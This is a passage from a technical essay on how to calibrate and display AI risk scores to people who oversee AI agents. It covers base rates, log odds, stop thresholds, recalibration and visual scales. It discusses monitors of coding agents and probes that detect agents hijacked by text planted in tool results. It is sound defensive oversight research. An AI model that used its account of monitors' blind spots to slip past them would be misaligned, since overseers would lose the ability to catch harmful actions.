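# Presenting AI uncertainty and risk estimates to human overseers: perceptual scales and display design

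## The overseer's decision and the score that informs it

The overseer of an AI system is a person who can let the system's output take effect, look into it further, or stop it. The output may be a diagnosis, a warning about a bank transfer, or a command proposed by an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by running code and using other software). An overseer with hundreds of cases a day cannot examine each one in full, so designers often add a score, a number that ranks the cases by how likely they are to be wrong or harmful. A display presents the score to the overseer as, for example, a percentage, a coloured bar, or a word such as "high". Designers need to choose a display that makes cases requiring different decisions look different.

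Coding agents show how hard the overseer's job can be. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate is weak evidence that users miss dangerous ones. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary ones. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. The experiment also didn't test how people would do if they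 could see the classifier's output.

European law will soon make some of this design work compulsory. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have interface tools for effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I.

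### Where scores come from

Many scores come from a classifier, a separate model that developers train or instruct to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Others come from asking the AI system how confident it is. A third source is the system's internal activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses a model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe, which is a small separate model, takes the activations from a middle layer of the large model. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products for each token, averages these sums over all the tokens and adds a constant. The result, z, can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function,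 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z to a score between 0 and 1, and the system can intervene when the score is above a chosen cutoff. Kramár and colleagues chose cutoffs that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with the most weight on false alarms about harmless requests.

A number between 0 and 1 looks like a probability but may not be one, and the same is true of the confidence a model states in words. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis, state its chance of settling each one, and then try. Over the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, the average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model settled nine, or 10.3%. The ranking was still informative, since the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had put at 75% or more, against 5 of the other 70.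 A mathematician could use these scores to choose which problem to hand over first, but would greatly overestimate the results by planning a year's work around a 62% success rate.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that commercial models were too confident on hard tests and not confident enough on easy ones, so no single correction would fix their stated confidence on every task. Designers also can't rely on picking the most capable model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the one whose stated confidence best matched its results.

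A score that ranks cases well may still be of little use for deciding which ones to stop, because measures of ranking average over every possible cutoff and an overseer uses only one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an agent that attackers tried to hijack by planting text in its tools' results. One probe had a 92% chance of scoring a random hijacked attempt above a random safe one, but with a cutoff set in advance to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a hijacked attempt. Gao classes this evidence as insufficient because the plan called for at least 40 such cases.

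Some scores measure the severity of harm rather than its likelihood. In a separate analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible change to a local file, 7 is on the level of deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible damage to a whole company. The overseer needs to know both severity and likelihood but uses them at different points in the decision, so a display that labels both "risk" makes mistakes more likely.

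### Base rate, calibration and log odds

A score becomes a risk estimate once someone converts it into the probability of a stated event over a stated unit, such as a step or a task. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless ten-step tasks, if the steps are independent. An overseer who mistakes a per-step figure for a per-task one will misjudge both the workload and the risk by a wide margin.

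The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs. If 20 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, the base rate is 0.2%. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the event occurs in about 10% of the cases marked 10%. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A program that marked every action 0.2% would be perfectly calibrated in this example but would not help the overseer choose between actions.

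Small probabilities are awkward to compare. For example, 0.1% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but the second is ten times the first. Log odds spread small probabilities out. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
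| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +4.6 |

An increase from 0.1% to 1% raises the log odds by 2.3, while an increase from 50% to 51%, which is slightly larger in percentage points, raises them by 0.04.

Log odds also make it easy to combine evidence, because evidence adds. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, and it gives a new action a score of 99%, or +4.6 in log odds. The training set's base rate was 50%, or 0, so the evidence in the action accounts for the whole 4.6. If the classifier is then used on traffic with a base rate of 0.2%, or −6.2, adding the same evidence gives −1.6, a probability of about 17%. The 99% was correct for the balanced training set, but an overseer who reads it as the action's risk in this traffic overestimates that risk by a factor of six.

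### The action threshold

How high must the risk be before the overseer should stop a case? Let p be the calibrated probability that an action is harmful, C_stop the cost of a needless stop, and C_miss the cost of a missed harm. A stop is needless only if the action was harmless, so stopping costs (1−p) × C_stop on average. Letting the action pass costs p × C_miss on average. Stopping is cheaper when

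(1−p) × C_stop < p × C_miss,

and solving for p gives

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Equivalently, the rule is to stop when the log odds of harm exceed log(C_stop/C_miss). Severity, which a 0-to-10 harm grade measures, belongs in C_miss, so it changes the threshold but not p.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result from a slightly different cost model. Every stop costs C, needed or not, and every harm that gets through costs L, so the best threshold is C/L. The two versions agree because the net cost of missing a harm is L minus the C that the overseer saved by not stopping. This second version suits an overseer who holds an action and inspects it, provided the inspection finds any harm, because the inspection takes the same time whether or not the action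 is harmful.

The rule depends on conditions that a workplace may not meet, starting with a calibrated score. Without calibration, an overseer can still look for the cutoff that works best in practice, but Flores and colleagues point out that this amounts to recalibrating the score indirectly. The rule also treats each case separately. A threshold that two hundred cases exceed is little help to an overseer with time for fifty inspections a day. That overseer needs the fifty worst cases, and a good ranking is enough to find them. Finally, the rule requires an estimate of C_miss, which is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, so Flores and colleagues propose judging forecasts over a range of plausible thresholds instead of a single one.

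### A running example

In a hypothetical company, AI agents propose 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. A monitoring program gives each action a calibrated risk estimate, which for simplicity takes one of only four values. A needless stop counts as a loss of 1 unit, for example a few minutes of somebody's time, and a missed harm counts as a loss of 199. The risk threshold for stopping an action is therefore 1/(1 + 199), or 0.5%.

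| Risk estimate | Actions | Harmful, on average | Cost of passing all | Cost of stopping all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 9,000 | 1.8 | 358.2 | 8,998.2 |
| 0.4% | 800 | 3.2 | 636.8 | 796.8 |
| 2.5% | 180 | 4.5 | 895.5 | 175.5 |
| 52.5% | 20 | 10.5 | 2,089.5 | 9.5 |

The overseer should stop the 200 actions in the bottom two rows and pass the rest, for a total loss of 1,180 units a day. Stopping only the 20 actions that are more likely harmful than not, those at 52.5%, would raise the loss to 1,900. Stopping nothing would raise it to 3,980, and stopping everything to 9,980.

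These figures are invented, but harm this rare is realistic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in use inside the company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited permissions. An automatic reviewer checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and the other three ended with a question to the user. Denials are only a rough guide to harm, since a reviewer can miss harmful actions and refuse harmless ones. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a second OpenAI system monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most one per ten thousand sessions. Many of those alerts came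 from staff who were deliberately testing the system.

The overseer's best policy in the example would be the same if the cost of a missed harm were anywhere between 39 and 249 instead of exactly 199. Any cost in that range puts the threshold between 0.4% and 2.5% and leads to the same 200 stops. Above 249, the overseer should also stop the 800 actions at 0.4%, which raises the daily total from 200 stops to 1,000.

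The overseer's decision in this example depends on a very small part of the scale. Of the 10,000 actions, 9,800 have a risk estimate below 0.5%. The difference between 0.4% and 2.5% decides whether an action passes, but it takes up only about a fiftieth of a linear scale from 0 to 100, so a reader will easily overlook it. The difference between 2.5% and 52.5% takes up half the scale and doesn't affect the decision, because the overseer should stop both actions.

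### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the estimate

An overseer who follows the policy perfectly still lets through an average of five harmful actions a day, all among the 9,800 with low estimates. Even if 0.4% is exactly the right probability for a group of actions, the score does not show which of them will do harm. Only further evidence about the particular action, such as the code it would run, can reduce this uncertainty about the outcome.

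Uncertainty about the estimate is doubt over whether 0.4% is the right figure. The conjecture experiment contains both kinds of uncertainty. Khaitan and colleagues put a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5% around the model's success rate of 10.3%, because nine successes in 87 attempts are too few to estimate the rate more precisely. More attempts would narrow the interval, but we still wouldn't know whether the model will settle the next conjecture.

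For rare harms, the second kind of uncertainty is large. Suppose the company checks 800 past actions that its monitor estimated at 0.4% and finds that three were harmful. The statistical method that Khaitan and colleagues used gives an interval from 0.13% to 1.1%, with the 0.5% threshold well inside it. With ten times the data, 32 harmful actions in 8,000, the interval still runs from 0.28% to 0.56%. If the overseer must stop or pass an action immediately, the width of the interval makes no difference, because under fixed costs only the average of the plausible values matters. The width does matter when the overseer can wait, because with an estimate this close to the threshold, it may well be worth finding out more before settling on a policy for those 800 actions a day.

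## Deciding whether a score is fit to be shown

Before choosing how to display a score, a designer has to decide whether the overseer should see it at all. The designer first needs to establish which event the score refers to, and then whether it is calibrated on the cases the overseer will see, whether it is a probability or only a rank, and whether it adds anything to what the overseer already knows. A score that fails one of these checks may still be useful without being shown, for example to sort a queue.

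### The event behind the number

Two tools can rate the same case differently even if both work as intended. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case in which a risk tool with three categories rated a man as high-risk for another sexual offence and a tool with five rated him as average risk. An "average" rating also compares a person with a group, so a judge can't tell from it how many people in that group go on to offend again.

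The word "harmful" is similarly ambiguous to an overseer of AI agents. It could mean that a command deletes data, goes beyond the user's instructions, or breaks a company rule, and these events have different base rates. A better label would be "chance that this command destroys or leaks data the user did not ask the agent to touch", which names the event and makes clear that the figure is for one command rather than a whole task.

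Scores taken directly from a language model often give the probability of the wrong event. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model places it. The probabilities the model gave to the tokens naming its choice averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the placements were correct. A token probability measures how strongly the model favours particular text, not the chance that it has understood the person. When the researchers asked the model to divide probability among the candidate pieces, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.44 to 0.15. Even then, a correct placement had only a 65% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one.

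### Recalibrating a raw score

Recalibration replaces each raw score with the frequency of harm among similar past cases. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes one simple method, uniform mass binning. The designer collects past cases with known outcomes, sorts them by raw score and divides them into bins with equal numbers of cases. A new case gets the observed frequency of harm in its bin. If 25 of the 1,000 past cases in a bin were harmful, every new case in that bin gets 2.5%.

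Bins of equal size work badly when harm is rare. Suppose the monitor in the running example ranks actions correctly but its raw numbers are wrong, and the company recalibrates it with ten bins of 1,000 actions each. The top bin contains all 20 actions with a true risk of 52.5%, all 180 at 2.5% and all 800 at 0.4%. On average 18.2 of these 1,000 actions are harmful, so the monitor would mark all 1,000 as 1.8%. That figure is calibrated, but it is above the 0.5% threshold, so the overseer would stop 1,000 actions a day instead of 200, and the daily loss would rise from 1,180 units to 1,340. Bins at the top of the list need to hold far fewer actions. A designer with few harmful examples can instead fit a straight line in log odds, which requires estimating only two numbers.

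The usual summary of miscalibration is also a poor guide here. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |observed frequency in bin m − stated probability in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. Suppose the monitor marked the 180 actions at 2.5% as 0.25% by mistake. The error would rise by only 0.04 percentage points, because those actions are less than 2% of the traffic. But the overseer would now let all 180 through, at an extra cost of 720 units a day. For rare harms it makes more sense to check calibration near the action threshold than on average.

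The outcomes used for recalibration must come from the traffic the overseer will see. If only the base rate differs from the training data, the designer can correct for it by adding a constant to every log odds, as in the earlier example where 99% became 17%. This correction fails if the harmful actions themselves have changed, for instance because attackers have found new methods. A stopped action has no outcome to record, so somebody has to judge whether it would have done harm. The company can't inspect 10,000 actions a day, but it can inspect a random sample from each bin, covering most of the high-scoring actions and a smaller share of the others.

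### Probability or rank

Some systems report a percentile, the share of cases with a lower score. In the running example, percentiles would correspond to these risks:

| Percentile of the action | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 50th | 0.02% |
| 95th | 0.4% |
| 99th | 2.5% |
| 99.9th | 52.5% |

An action whose risk score is at the 95th percentile is harmless 249 times out of 250, and the overseer should let it pass. But an overseer who sees "95" on a risk display will probably think harm is likely.

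Better ranking cannot fix this, because only 20 actions a day are harmful. Even if a perfect monitor put all 20 at the top, only 4% of the 500 actions above the 95th percentile would be harmful. In general, the average risk in the top fraction q of cases can't exceed the base rate divided by q.

Percentiles also don't reflect changes in the overall level of danger. If an attack raised the number of harmful actions from 20 to 200 in one day, there would still be 100 actions above the 99th percentile. An overseer deciding whether to stop a particular action therefore needs the probability. A display that shows a rank should label it in words, such as "riskier than 95% of today's actions", and give the probability as well.

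### Whether the score adds anything

A calibrated probability can still be useless to an overseer who already has the same information. Suppose an overseer reads a command, notices that it copies a password file, and correctly puts the risk at 17%. If the monitor also gives 17%, based on the same password file, the right estimate is still 17%. But if the overseer treats the monitor's score as independent evidence and counts the password file twice, the log odds rise from −1.6 to about +3.0, a probability of 95%.

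Designers can use past cases to test whether a score adds anything to an overseer's own judgement. They group the cases by the judgement the overseer made without seeing the score, then check whether harm becomes more frequent within each group as the score rises. If it doesn't, the score adds nothing for that overseer, even if it ranks cases well overall.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded the data for such a test at two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the suggestions of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When the humans and the AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's stated confidence worked about as well as guessing. In one round the team correctly answered "nitrogen", while one AI teammate said "carbon" with 93% confidence and the other said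 "nitrogen" with 87%. Disagreements are the cases where advice could change a decision, so a score that is uninformative there is of little use, even if it is informative when everybody agrees. The question writers had deliberately sought questions that were hard for both humans and AI, so the agents' confidence may be more useful on ordinary questions.

People often prefer evidence to a number if they can get it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The display always gave the system's certainty as a number, and participants could open the documents behind the verdict. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the certainty was high or low and whether the verdict was right or wrong. But they had up to five minutes per claim, and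 at five minutes each, 10,000 actions would take over 800 hours to review. So an overseer of agents needs the score to choose which actions to open, and may have little use for it after opening one.

### Can overseers learn to correct a bad score?

Calibration would matter less if people could learn from experience that a monitor's "90%" really means 60%. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 participants. In each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second and saw which colour an AI said was most common, along with the AI's confidence. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were in fact equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every condition, but the relation between its confidence and accuracy varied between conditions.

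| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who started with an overconfident or underconfident AI eventually did as well as those in the standard condition. In the reversed condition, where low confidence meant that the AI was probably right, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. Participants were counted as failing to learn if their accuracy over the last 20 trials did not exceed 60%.

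Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model, linear in log odds, in which people have a general level of trust in the AI and a sensitivity to its confidence, and adjust both after each surprise. Participants initially behaved as if the AI were right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. In the reversed condition, the participants who learned came to read the scale backwards. The others' estimated sensitivity ended close to zero, which suggests that they stopped using the score without discovering that reading it in reverse would have helped them.

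So with plenty of feedback, a score that is consistently too high or too low does little lasting damage, provided that a higher score still means a higher chance. But the experiment made learning very easy, because the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so cleanly that an ideal observer could have reached 97% accuracy, and feedback was always immediate. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

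Learning from outcomes will be far harder for overseers of rare harms. Fifty trials with an AI that is wrong half the time contain about 25 errors. Among actions with a 2.5% risk, an overseer would have to see about 1,000 outcomes to find 25 harmful ones. The running example has 180 such actions a day, so this would take five or six days if the overseer saw every outcome, and nearly four months if they saw one in twenty, by which time the developers may well have replaced the monitor.

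The feedback that does arrive is also likely to be lopsided. Suppose the overseer follows the best policy and someone later inspects only the stopped actions. On an average day, the overseer will hear about 185 needless stops and 15 justified ones, but not about the five harmful actions that got through. Although 200 stops a day is the right number, the overseer might naturally conclude that the monitor is too cautious and start ignoring it. A company that pools inspections from all its overseers can correct the score much faster than any one overseer can.

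### The overseer's own confidence

Calibration may not be enough even if the company does all this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez consider a person who already has some confidence of their own before seeing the AI's. They assume the person is rational in the modest sense that a rise in either confidence, with everything else the same, never makes them less likely to act. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sensible guide, yet no decision rule that fits this assumption gives the best decisions.

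A made-up example shows how that can happen. A monitor scores 2,000 actions, putting half at 1% risk and half at 3%. The overseer has looked at each action separately and is worried about half of them. Attackers have disguised some harmful actions so well that they look ordinary to both the monitor and the overseer. If an action gets 3% from the monitor but doesn't worry the overseer, or worries the overseer but gets only 1%, the lower assessment is usually based on evidence that clears the action.

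| | Monitor says 1% | Monitor says 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer not worried | 9 of 500 harmful (1.8%) | 1 of 500 harmful (0.2%) |
| Overseer worried | 1 of 500 harmful (0.2%) | 29 of 500 harmful (5.8%) |

The monitor is perfectly calibrated, since 10 of the 1,000 actions it rates at 1% and 30 of the 1,000 it rates at 3% are harmful. The overseer's worry is informative too, because the actions that worry the overseer are three times as likely to be harmful as the others. With the usual threshold of 0.5%, the overseer should stop actions when the monitor's estimate and the overseer's worry are both high or both low, and pass the rest, for a loss of 1,360 units. But under this rule, an overseer who isn't worried would stop an action rated at 1% and pass one rated at 3%, which no sensible person would do without being told to. The best rule such a person might follow is to stop everything, for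 a loss of 1,960 units.

The problem disappears if the score is aligned with the overseer's confidence. Alignment here means that if the AI's confidence and the overseer's are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the event is at least as frequent in the first group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that under perfect alignment there is always a best policy that a rational person could follow. To achieve alignment, they recalibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the monitor would show a worried overseer 0.2% or 5.8% and an unworried one 1.8% or 0.2%. The system therefore needs a measure of the overseer's confidence before it shows the score.

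The guarantee for approximate alignment is weak when harms are rare and expensive. With the running example's costs, the theorem limits the extra loss to about 200 × α per action, where α is the largest violation of alignment that the designer tolerates. If α is 0.01, the theorem allows an extra loss of 2 units per action, which is worse than stopping every action. To limit the extra loss to 200 units a day, α must be about 0.0001, and the number of labelled cases needed for the theorem's guarantee grows at least as fast as 1/α². A company with 20 harmful actions a day will not collect that many.

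The first evidence from real decisions was indirect. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgements on four tasks, such as recognising a city from a photograph. People helped by the AI outperformed the AI alone only on the city task, which was also the best aligned. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advised caution until someone had run a proper experiment.

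*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 participants. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the confidence of a perfectly calibrated AI and could change their guess. The experimenters varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with participants' own by biasing which cards participants saw. Among participants whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess than those in the badly aligned group.

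That figure overstates what a designer could gain, because designers can change the score but can't choose what evidence people find. When the experimenters realigned the AI's confidence without changing the cards, people made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence of an improvement was very strong for people whose first guess was right, but weak for those whose first guess was wrong. The realignment removed less than half of the largest violation, so a more thorough correction might help more.

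*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) suggests that alignment could also make a good rule easier to learn. If an overseer has five levels of confidence and the monitor can show any whole percentage from 0 to 100, there are 505 combinations, and without alignment each may need its own decision. With perfect alignment, the overseer needs only five cutoffs, one for each confidence level. In the worst case, the total loss from learning over T decisions grows at least as fast as √(505 × T) without alignment, but no faster than √(5 × T × log T) with it, up to constant factors. The proof assumes that the person learns every outcome and can work out what the other decision would have led to. A trader can do that by watching a stock they didn't buy, but an overseer who blocks a command usually can't find out what it would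 have done.

People's own confidence also changes, and *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that it drifts towards the AI's. For somebody who is overconfident, the drift helps if the AI is less confident than they are and does harm if it is more confident. If a company recalibrates a score against judgements that overseers made after weeks of seeing that score, it will partly be measuring the score's influence on them.

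I would check for alignment before trying to build it. A table like the one above, filled in from past cases, will show whether any combinations of the overseer's instinct and the monitor's score lead to the wrong decision. If there is a large one, a short written rule about it may do more good than a score that changes with the overseer's instinct.

### Showing the score or hiding it

Experiments comparing showing an AI's confidence with hiding it give mixed results. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people classify blurry images with the help of one of three image classifiers, all of an older type. With the best classifier, showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the worst, which was less accurate than the participants, it lowered the odds by 23%. With the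 middle one, it made no significant difference.

The weak classifier was also the worst calibrated, so the experiment can't show whether low accuracy or misleading confidence caused the harm. The confidence display also showed every plausible category, each in a shade of green, while the other display showed only the top choice. With the two weaker classifiers, people who saw the shades were more likely to abandon their first answer, perhaps just because they had more alternatives to consider.

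More recent work gives little reason to expect a large benefit from showing a bare number. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's answers with or without its probabilities for each option, on questions selected so that the AI was right 60% of the time. On logic questions, people scored 47.0% with the probabilities and 48.5% with only the answer. On visual puzzles, the group with probabilities had the highest average, 60.5%, but the differences between the forms of AI support were not significant. With only 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

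The same probabilities would have been more useful in a simple rule than they were when shown to participants. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was far enough ahead of its second, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. They did this calculation after the experiment, so the figure may be somewhat too high, but it suggests that a score can help decide who handles a case even when people gain little from seeing it.

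People may also resist a number they should trust. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were truthful, with help from a fictitious lie detector. Its verdicts appeared on a slider, with the confident ones near the ends. The more confident a verdict of deception was, the further participants moved away from it. The size of the adjustment did not grow in the same way for confident verdicts of truthfulness, so the extra room to move back from the end of the scale can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people assume honesty by default and dislike accusing others of lying.

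This reluctance made people less accurate. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the more accurate version of the detector scored 0.90 alone, while people who used it scored 0.76. All the participants saw the detector's confidence, so we don't know whether hiding it would have helped. Overseers may be less reluctant to stop a program than to call a person a liar, but the finding could well apply to a bank employee who has to question a customer's transfer.

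The case for hiding a poor score is strongest when the score flags the wrong cases. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves from their puzzle game and asked whether the AI had chosen the right piece. With the AI's usual vague messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves. When the AI's messages described the piece precisely and included doubts about moves the experimenters knew were wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. Real systems cannot identify their errors this accurately. When the experimenters instead used the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, people deferred to the warnings but did not make better decisions. The experimenters conclude that such warnings can do more harm than good.

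A company that has counted how often past actions with a given score were harmful can recalibrate the score, so it has no reason to show the flawed one. People can learn how a flawed score errs, as they did in the dots experiment, and a track record could spare them months of experience, but recalibration makes that learning unnecessary. The display should still include the counts, so that the overseer can see how much evidence is behind a figure like 2.5%. It might read: "Of 1,000 past actions with a score like this, 25 were harmful." A company without the counts doesn't know what its score means and shouldn't ask overseers to guess. It can use the score to sort the queue until it has inspected enough cases.

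A track record also has to cover the relevant cases. Overall accuracy is almost meaningless when harms are rare, since a program that approved every action in the running example would be 99.8% accurate.

### Before or after the overseer's own judgement

Once a designer decides that a score is worth showing, they have to choose when to show it. An overseer who sees it immediately may check only what it flags. Showing it later lets the overseer form an opinion first, but they may then be unwilling to change that opinion.

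*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared the two by testing students trained to look for cancers in breast X-rays. Each participant saw 1,000 images per condition, of which 100 contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of those 100 images, marked the wrong place in 20 and was missing in the other 20. It also appeared on a quarter of the healthy images. The box is a cue, not a probability, so the results apply to risk scores only by analogy.

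In the comparison of immediate and delayed cues, 20 people missed 29% of the cancers when the box appeared with the image, and 21% when they searched and answered alone before seeing the box. False alarms did not differ significantly. The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. Where the box was right, the delay raised misses from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that people who had already decided there was no cancer sometimes dismissed a correct cue. The advantage of searching first would therefore shrink with a more accurate aid, and might reverse.

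In a separate experiment, participants searched each image themselves and could then choose whether to see the cue. They opened it on only 34% of trials. They missed more cancers than when the cue appeared automatically (32% versus 26%), but raised fewer false alarms (17% versus 30%). They were not significantly more likely to open the cue when a cancer was present, so giving them the choice did little to direct the cue to the images where it was needed.

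The trivia teams also answered before seeing any advice, and they too clung to their first answers. Gor and colleagues found that when one of a team's two AI teammates repeated the team's mistake, the team failed to take up a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Recording an early judgement is still useful because it lets the company test whether the score adds anything and whether it is aligned with the overseer. But the display should make it easy for overseers to change their minds, for example by showing the evidence behind the score next to their first answer.

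An overseer can't review 10,000 agent actions a day, so the monitor's scores determine which ones they see. This selection reveals part of the score. If the queue contains only the 200 actions above the threshold, the overseer knows before reading anything that each has a risk of at least 2.5%, and that on average 7.5% of them are harmful. A company that wants a more independent first judgement can mix in some randomly chosen low-risk actions without marking them. Inspecting these takes extra time, but it also provides outcomes for actions that overseers would otherwise never examine, which the company needs for recalibration.

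## Choosing a linear, logarithmic or log-odds scale

The choice of scale determines how far apart different risks appear. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal differences in probability, so the step from 1% to 2% is as long as the step from 50% to 51%. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 0.1% is as far from 1% as 1% is from 10%. A log-odds scale is almost the same as a logarithmic one for small probabilities, but it also stretches the range just below 100%.

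Suppose the monitor in the running example shows each action's risk on a bar 200 pixels long. The linear bar covers 0 to 100%, the logarithmic bar 0.01% to 100%, and the log-odds bar 0.01% to 99.99%. The table gives each risk's distance in pixels from the left end.

| Risk | Linear | Logarithmic | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.4% | 0.8 | 80 | 40 |
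| 0.5% (action threshold) | 1 | 85 | 43 |
| 1% | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 120 | 60 |
| 52.5% | 105 | 186 | 101 |
| 99% | 198 | 199.8 | 150 |
| 99.9% | 199.8 | 199.98 | 175 |

Risks of 0.1% and 1% are only 1.8 pixels apart on the linear bar and 50 pixels apart on the logarithmic bar. But the logarithmic bar puts 99% and 99.9% only a fifth of a pixel apart. The log-odds bar puts 25 pixels between the values in each pair, which is half the logarithmic bar's spacing for small risks.

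### What people can see

Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. One of its basic measurements is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that people detect at a set rate, often half the time. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that this difference grows with the stimulus. Somebody who can only just tell 105 grams from 100 grams will need about 210 grams to notice a difference from 200. If I is the starting intensity and ΔI the just noticeable difference, Weber's law is

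ΔI / I = k.

The constant k is the Weber fraction, which is 5% in this example. The law is a good approximation for many kinds of stimulus over a wide middle range of intensities, but it fails for very weak stimuli.

A linear bar can fail for rare harms because the screen has too few pixels. If the bar for 100% is 200 pixels long, the bar for 1% is 2 pixels long and the bar for 0.1% is a fifth of a pixel, which a screen can't draw. If we assume for illustration that the Weber fraction for bar length is also 5%, and that Weber's law holds for bars of any length, viewers could easily tell these two bars apart if the screen could draw them, because one is ten times as long as the other. A designer could therefore fix the problem by making the bar cover a narrower range.

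The logarithmic bar has enough pixels, but it is more precise for low risks than for high ones. At 0.4% the bar is 80 pixels long and a just noticeable difference is 4 pixels, so people could just tell 0.4% from 0.48%. At 52.5% the bar is 186 pixels long and a just noticeable difference is about 9 pixels, so the next higher risk that looks different is about 81%. The greater precision at low risks suits the running example, in which the difficult decisions are near 0.5%.

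### Fechner, Stevens and the strength of a sensation

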